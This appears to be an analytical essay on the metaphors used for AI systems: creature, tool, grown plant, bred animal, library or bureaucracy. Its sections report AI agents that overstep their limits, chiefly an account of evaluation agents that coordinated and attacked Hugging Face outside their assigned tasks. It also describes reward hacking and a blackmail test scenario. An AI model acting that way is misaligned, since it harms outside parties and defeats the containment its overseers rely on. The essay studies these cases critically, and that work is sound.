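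In his speech that October, Clark compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but with AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". In a note added to the published version, he explained that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. He fears behaviour that nobody can fully explain or predict.

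Clark gives his audience only two options, a creature or a pile of clothes, but his best evidence, the video-game boat, fits neither. He says there is no difference between the boat and a language model that pursues some confusing reward for being helpful. Yet few people would call the program that steered the boat a creature. If he is right about the likeness, a machine can behave in unexpected and unwanted ways without being a creature. The comparison is a good argument against calling AI "simple and predictable", but it does little to show that AI is a creature.

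He also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes seemed to act as though it were aware of being a tool. From this he concludes that future systems will surely think for themselves about how they might want to be designed, though he accepts that today's systems don't. The word "creature" makes this forecast sound more natural than his evidence does.

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, responded to Clark on X by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting governments to write rules that suit your own company. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) takes the core claim to be that talk of AI safety is just a commercial tactic, and calls this claim convenient for people who want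 faster development. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, so people should check what its founders say. But Sacks's accusation is about Clark's motives, which have no bearing on whether the boat went in circles.

Other critics object to the personification. The Decoder, a news site that covered the speech, notes that many researchers regard language models as very advanced pattern matchers, not conscious beings. Clark could accept this and keep most of his argument, since a chess program isn't conscious either and still finds moves that nobody expected. But by saying he was sure the pile of clothes was "coming to life", he made it likely that people would think he was calling the models conscious.

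The philosopher Mariana Lins Costa (2026) argues that safety researchers project intentions and personas onto AI systems, and that this affects how they build their tests as well as how they interpret the results. Better wording wouldn't solve this problem. Her examples include an Anthropic test in which a model playing a company's email agent, "Alex", can blackmail an executive over an affair. Anthropic's later research gives her worry some support, because the internal state of Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed to words like "fictional" while it was reading the emails in a blackmail scenario. A test written like a thriller may partly measure how a model continues thrillers. Evidence from agents doing a task without a scripted role would be better.

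### What happened in July 2026

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI testing group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents made contact with one another during a July 2026 evaluation. The report also found that about 700 of these agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, despite recognising in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

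Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* collects early news coverage of the incident, including a report in The Hill that the agents "went rogue" and an AP story that mentioned *The Terminator*. People have since explained the incident in at least three ways.

*Malfunction* would mean that something broke, like the wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick. This is the weakest explanation, because a broken part may produce errors but doesn't usually lead hundreds of agents to work towards the same result. "Malfunction" can also just mean that the system did something its makers didn't want, which is true here but doesn't explain why it happened.

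The *misconfiguration* explanation attributes the incident to how OpenAI set up the test. The company had relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. Stephen Casper of Harvard, quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, said the test seemed neither well isolated nor well monitored. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, likewise calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem, meaning that the engineering around the models matters more than whether they had the right aims. This explanation has good evidence behind it but is incomplete. Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach another company but not why they did, since a passive machine, such as a parked car, would have stayed where it was even with nothing to contain it.

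*Pursuit of a goal* fills that gap. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation blamed extreme persistence on difficult tasks and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. The boat did the same with its barrel. The agents didn't need to hate Hugging Face or want anything beyond success in the test.

Experts who accept this explanation can still disagree about whether the agents did as they were told. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the system hadn't gone rogue, because "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without any malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable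 way to do the task. Woodward is judging whether the system did the task, while Hobbhahn is also judging how it did it. Samuel and Wiener could have had the same argument, and Hobbhahn's view is more useful for deciding whether to give an agent a long task.

Misconfiguration and goal pursuit can both explain what the agents did, and they need different remedies. Better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. OpenAI could find out whether isolation is enough by running similar agents in a properly sealed copy of the test. If the agents still looked for a way out, isolation would have made the behaviour less harmful without removing it.

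### Tools, persons and responsibility

People who think of agents only as tools can miss this second problem. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports and disputes an argument that agents have no agency and so are little cause for worry. One critic it quotes objects to seeing intent in "the statistical generation of goal seeking behavior". The critic may be right that there was no intent, but the goal-seeking behaviour still did the damage, and a security team would still have to plan for agents that look for ways round a barrier. A hammer doesn't do this, so someone who thinks of an agent as a hammer may guard against careless users and forget to limit what the agent can reach.

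Comparing agents with people can lead to the opposite mistake. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the July agents as a civilisation in which some had "sacrificed" themselves for the others. Olson objected that there is no evidence they felt anything or understood death, and that such language distracts from the failures of people at OpenAI, which admits it saw warning signs months earlier and didn't act on them. Patel replied that the behaviour is hard to understand without words like intention and collaboration. Dennett's method justifies those words because they help people predict what agents will do next. It doesn't justify "sacrificed" if the word implies that an agent valued its own survival and gave it up, because the persistence OpenAI described is enough to predict the same behaviour.

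Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes the point about responsibility more strongly in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She says it is convenient for OpenAI if people believe its models have autonomy or intent, because that makes the company look less responsible and its product more powerful. Samuel made a similar complaint in 1981, accusing people who shared Wiener's fears of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Both are right that blaming the machine can excuse the people responsible. But Khlaaf treats autonomy and poor engineering as rival explanations, even though a company that knows its agents are persistent has more reason to contain them.

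It isn't clear how often personification shifts blame. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording didn't change whom readers held responsible for harm. An account that leaves out the missed warnings may mislead readers more than one that includes them but calls the agents brave.

Clark tells of a schoolteacher who had a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a car that wouldn't move. The teacher honked and screamed, knowing that it was a robot car and that nothing could be done. Honking works only if somebody inside the car can respond. But a real robot car would still have a company behind it, which could be made to explain the delay and pay for any damage.

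A law that held only a software agent liable for harm could leave victims with nothing and the agent's developer with no reason to be careful. People can already sue companies, which, like software agents, don't have minds, but a company has money to pay damages and managers who can change what it does. An agent has neither unless someone provides them. The European Union's product liability rules avoid these problems by holding manufacturers liable for defective software.

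The comparison with a ferocious animal, which failed for the car in the 1907 Georgia case, suits a software agent better. A bull can get through a gap in a fence that nobody knew about, without any instruction, and its owner may still have to pay for the damage.

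## Whether learned systems are built or grown

A farmer chooses a bull's parents, feeds it and fences it in, but the animal develops by itself rather than being assembled from parts. Some people who make language models describe their work in a similar way. According to Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah likes to say that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and Amodei himself compares training one to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would kill everyone, called a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". Other writers prefer to compare language models with print, markets and government offices. These comparisons are newer than those with the car or the clockwork boy, but should be tested in the same way.

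### What the grower decides

Amodei spells out the likeness in a footnote. A grower chooses the species, the water, the sunlight and perhaps a trellis, which determine roughly where the plant goes but not its exact shape. A developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's inner mechanisms form from those. As an argument, this becomes:

1. A grower sets the conditions, and the plant's structure emerges.
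2. So the grower neither specifies that structure nor foresees it in detail.
3. A developer also only sets conditions.
4. So the developer neither specifies nor foresees in detail what the model will do.

The word "only" in the third line covers a lot of decisions:

| Stage | What developers choose | What they don't choose |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The model's size and how its parts connect | What each part ends up doing |
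| Data | Sources, filters and labels | Which patterns the model picks up and which passages it memorises |
| Objective | What counts as an error | The abilities that turn out to reduce it |
| Later training | Which replies score well, and who or what scores them | How the model earns a high score |
| Release | Who can use the model, with what tools and safeguards | What people will ask of it |

The linguist Emily Bender (2025) points out in lecture slides that people make decisions about data at every point, including who should apply the labels and how to check them.

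Even so, the argument holds for "specify". A plant's cells determine where each leaf grows, and the training algorithm computes each weight. These mechanisms differ, but neither the gardener nor the developer specifies the final structure.

The best evidence on whether developers can foresee how a trained model will behave comes from an experiment by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. They trained the same language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. On ordinary test questions, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" means that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Nobody could have told from the ordinary scores which versions would fail.

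### Where the garden differs

Comparing a learned system to a plant makes training sound more predictable than it is. A gardener who sows tomato seed knows from earlier tomato plants how tall the new ones will get and what usually goes wrong with them. A new model doesn't belong to a species with known habits, although developers can predict some things about it from earlier models. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error on a set of computer code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but that some abilities remained hard to predict.

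The comparison to growing a plant also makes developers sound more helpless than they are. They can read and change every weight in a model, which no gardener can do with a cell. Anthropic once strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of its models, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. It seems fair to reply, in defense of the comparison, that developers are more like geneticists, who can read and edit a plant's whole genome but still can't work out from it everything the plant will do.

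In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott has mixed feelings about the phrase. He likes that "grow" can take either the plant or the person as its subject, which keeps human effort in view, and that it quickly explains how people can create something without fully understanding it. But he objects that it doesn't specify what developers fail to understand. According to Trott, they can't say in advance which abilities will come from learning to predict text, or exactly how the weights produce the abilities they find.

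He imagines a machine of cogs and levers whose owners train it to puff out certain patterns of exhaust. It learns to do this, but they discover that it has also learned to drive. They know every cog and what they trained the machine to do, but not why it drives or which cogs steer it. This example is clearer than the plant analogy because it separates these two gaps in their understanding. But because the machine is imaginary, it can't provide evidence about models.

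Readers can easily take more from "grown" than Trott does. In *AI Is Grown, Not Built*, Twyman recommends the phrase as a pitch to lawmakers and the public, who he thinks will stop listening if anyone mentions weights. He compares AI to the peach trees and string beans in his uncle's garden, calls their growth "a magical black box", and says no one understands how generative AI works. That goes beyond Amodei's claim, since developers understand the training procedure and some of what it produces. An article in IT Brief New Zealand says "we're nurturing entities", which makes developers sound more like parents than gardeners. *Darwin in the machine* (Nugen, 2025) examines researchers' related habit of using evolutionary language that makes AI sound like a separate, autonomous species.

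The word "grown" can also make a company's choices sound natural. Mother Jones' *How Nature Metaphors Shade Technology Companies From Scrutiny* (2023) makes this complaint about the industry in general, and it could apply here too. Llama 3.1, for example, learned from pirated novels because Meta trained it on them. Bender (2026) insists that the systems people lump together as "AI" are separate and "all purpose-built". She is right that they have a purpose, but that doesn't rule out their being grown, since farmers also grow wheat for a purpose. Her claim that the systems are separate fits a chess program and a protein-folding system, but it fits less well when a single language model translates, writes code and answers questions with the same weights.

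Describing AI as grown doesn't commit anyone to a view about whether it is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares use the growing metaphor to argue that people must stop developing AI. Amodei calls the technology's progress "inexorable", but he compares it to a bus that people can steer but not stop, rather than to something that grows. The Conversation (2026) warns that misleading AI metaphors encourage a false sense of inevitability, but the experiment by Hou and colleagues tested human-like wording, not comparisons with plants.

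### From "grown" to "dangerous"

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much larger conclusion from the comparison than Amodei or Trott. In a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, they write that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it". They add that "You don't get what you train for". They compare training with the evolution of the peacock's tail, which nobody could have predicted and which makes it harder for the bird to escape predators. Lawfare's review treats this as a core source of danger in their argument.

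Something can be grown and poorly understood without being dangerous. People ate wheat for about ten thousand years before anyone knew what a gene was. They managed because a bad crop was obvious within the year and farmers could sow something else. To argue that AI is dangerous because it is grown, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, that a badly trained AI's faults might not become apparent until nobody could correct them. That may be true, but evidence for it has to come from AI systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely in their book on "lengthy parables and analogies" in place of evidence.

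Understanding AI finds a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They guess that a superintelligent AI could work out how DNA works within a week and then design living things to order. But if some grown systems are too complex for anyone to predict, they should be too complex for the AI as well, and it would have to run slow experiments as people do. This is a good objection to the one-week estimate. It does less to show that such an AI would be safe, because slow experiments can also lead to harm. Midgley's team found leaded petrol by trial and error, and it harmed a great many people.

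### Breeding hens and foxes

Selective breeding is a better analogy for learned systems than gardening, because breeders keep making choices and still get traits they didn't intend. For example, breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can produce vicious birds, since a hen may lay well because she bullies her cage-mates. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir of Purdue University instead bred from the cages that did best as a group, and yearly deaths fell from 68% to 9% within a few generations.

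The comparison works because breeding and reward training both select for a result, and whatever helps to produce the result comes with it. Eggs per hen was a poor measure of what farmers wanted, just as points were a poor measure of racing for OpenAI's boat. Muir solved the problem by changing what he measured, without finding the genes for bullying. Developers can often do the same, though they first have to notice that something is wrong.

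In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for tameness alone, and some of their descendants had floppy ears and patchy coats. Many people concluded that selecting for tameness had produced these traits. Sixty years later Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes came from Canadian fur farm stock, in which some of the traits already existed. Similarly, a habit that appears in a chatbot after reward training may date from its earlier training on text. Developers can check this more easily than Belyaev could, because they can keep a copy of the model from before reward training and test it.

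Breeders have to wait for useful variations to turn up by chance, whereas in the first stage of training a program calculates which way to adjust every weight. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the optimizer finds its answers "by trial and error". That describes reward training fairly well but is misleading about the first stage. Bred animals such as hens and foxes also inherited hunger and fear from ancestors that had to survive. A model has no such ancestors, so the comparison with breeding gives no reason to expect it to have these drives.

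### Libraries, markets and offices

The rival account starts from institutions instead of organisms. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with earlier ways of organising what people know. Print gives readers access to what strangers have written. A market price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, so a buyer doesn't need to know any of them. They argue that large models do something of both, summarising a huge body of human writing and letting people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing, through a machine, on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

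The account is most useful for showing who gains and who loses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how.

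Any summary leaves out detail, and somebody may profit from what is missing. This applies to anything that summarises, including models. Developers train a model to do well on average, which makes it somewhat worse on rare cases, so people whose situations seldom appear in the data are likely to get worse answers. Farrell and colleagues also expect a familiar conflict over money, in which writers want more for their work and the companies that distribute it want to pay less.

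They also claim that it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) writes more bluntly that the models don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does, and that fearing they will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about "card catalogs going feral".

A card catalogue can't get out of control because a reader has to open the drawer and act on what is in it. A chatbot that drafts a letter is fairly similar, since a person still has to send it, but a software agent acts without waiting for a person. Shalizi says that prompting a model to be an agent only gets it to produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. Perhaps so, but if that text is a command to delete a file and the agent runs it, the file is still deleted.

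Reward training also makes a model less like a summary. Shalizi concedes in a footnote that developers can teach a model to depart from the pattern of its training text, and that training on human feedback partly aims at this. Suppose a model has seen two ways of repairing a fault in a program and writes the common one 90% of the time and the rare one 10%. An automatic test gives the common repair 2 points and the rare one 9. In a widely used form of reward training, developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its old habits. The ideal balance between the reward and the penalty multiplies each old share by a factor that grows with the score. If that factor doubles with every point, the result is:

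- common repair: 0.9 × 2² = 3.6
- rare repair: 0.1 × 2⁹ = 51.2
- new share of the rare repair: 51.2 / (3.6 + 51.2) = 93%

The test, not anything people wrote about the repair, led the model to prefer the one that few programmers used. Defenders of the cultural account can reply that this kind of training only chooses among things the model could already produce, since the rare repair would have stayed at a share of zero if it had started there. But a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including repairs that nobody has written.

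In October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen put a version of this objection to Alison Gopnik in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*. He said that the *Science* article ignores reasoning models, which can prove some theorems. Gopnik replied that these models find patterns in the reasoning steps people have written down and reproduce them elsewhere. She asked who knows more, Cowen or the Berkeley library. The library comparison is a good answer to someone who is impressed by a chatbot's exam results, but a library, unlike a reasoning model, doesn't get better at algebra by attempting problems and having them marked. Gopnik also said she would be impressed by a model that designed experiments revealing something new about the world.

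A list of short answers on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that AI can already go beyond its training data or do without human data. AlphaZero did so in chess, but Farrell and colleagues are writing about models trained on human culture, and they accept that other systems might one day be agents. The distinction between such models and agents is getting harder to maintain. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards using reward training to develop language models that set goals, plan far ahead and change strategy. Describing this aim doesn't show that anyone has achieved it. Still, Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 essay mentions only briefly that developers process models further so that they can "carry out more complex tasks", and for a software agent, this further processing is what matters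 most.

Of the institutions on the list, a bureaucracy does best on this test. An office can pursue an aim for years, even one that none of its staff cares about. Shalizi retells a story from January 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to try out a theorem-proving program before their computer had arrived. They gave Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students each a card with one part of the program on it, and the group proved the theorems. Nobody had to understand the whole proof. A system can therefore carry out a plan without any one mind directing it, which makes a bureaucracy a better guide to software agents than a library. But clerks can object to an order or tell a newspaper about it, and a software agent has no clerks, so developers have to add checks of their own.

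### Doing without a comparison

Shalizi also describes language models without comparing them to anything, as "parametric probability models of symbol sequences". The description is exact, but most people would learn nothing from it. *Language of algorithms* (2025) warns that experts' shorthand can be opaque or misleading to everyone else. Ordinary technical words such as "training", "learning" and "memorise" can mislead too, because they all began as comparisons with people or animals. Newell and Simon preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". Shalizi thinks their name would have led to fewer myths, which is probably true, but the public would also have understood very little from it.

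Trott has decided to try a plain sentence in place of "grown, not made". He says, roughly, that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. A version for someone who has never heard of a model would need to be longer:

*Developers choose a large collection of text, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and a way of scoring what comes out. A computer adjusts the numbers until the scores improve. Nobody picks the numbers one by one, and nobody can yet tell from them everything the program will do, so developers have to find out much of it by testing.*

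This explanation requires no mathematics and includes the developers' choices. A reader may still ask how anyone can make something without knowing how it works. Muir's hens are a useful answer because the reader already knows which part of the example applies. Muir chose what to measure, then had to wait to see what kind of hen he got.
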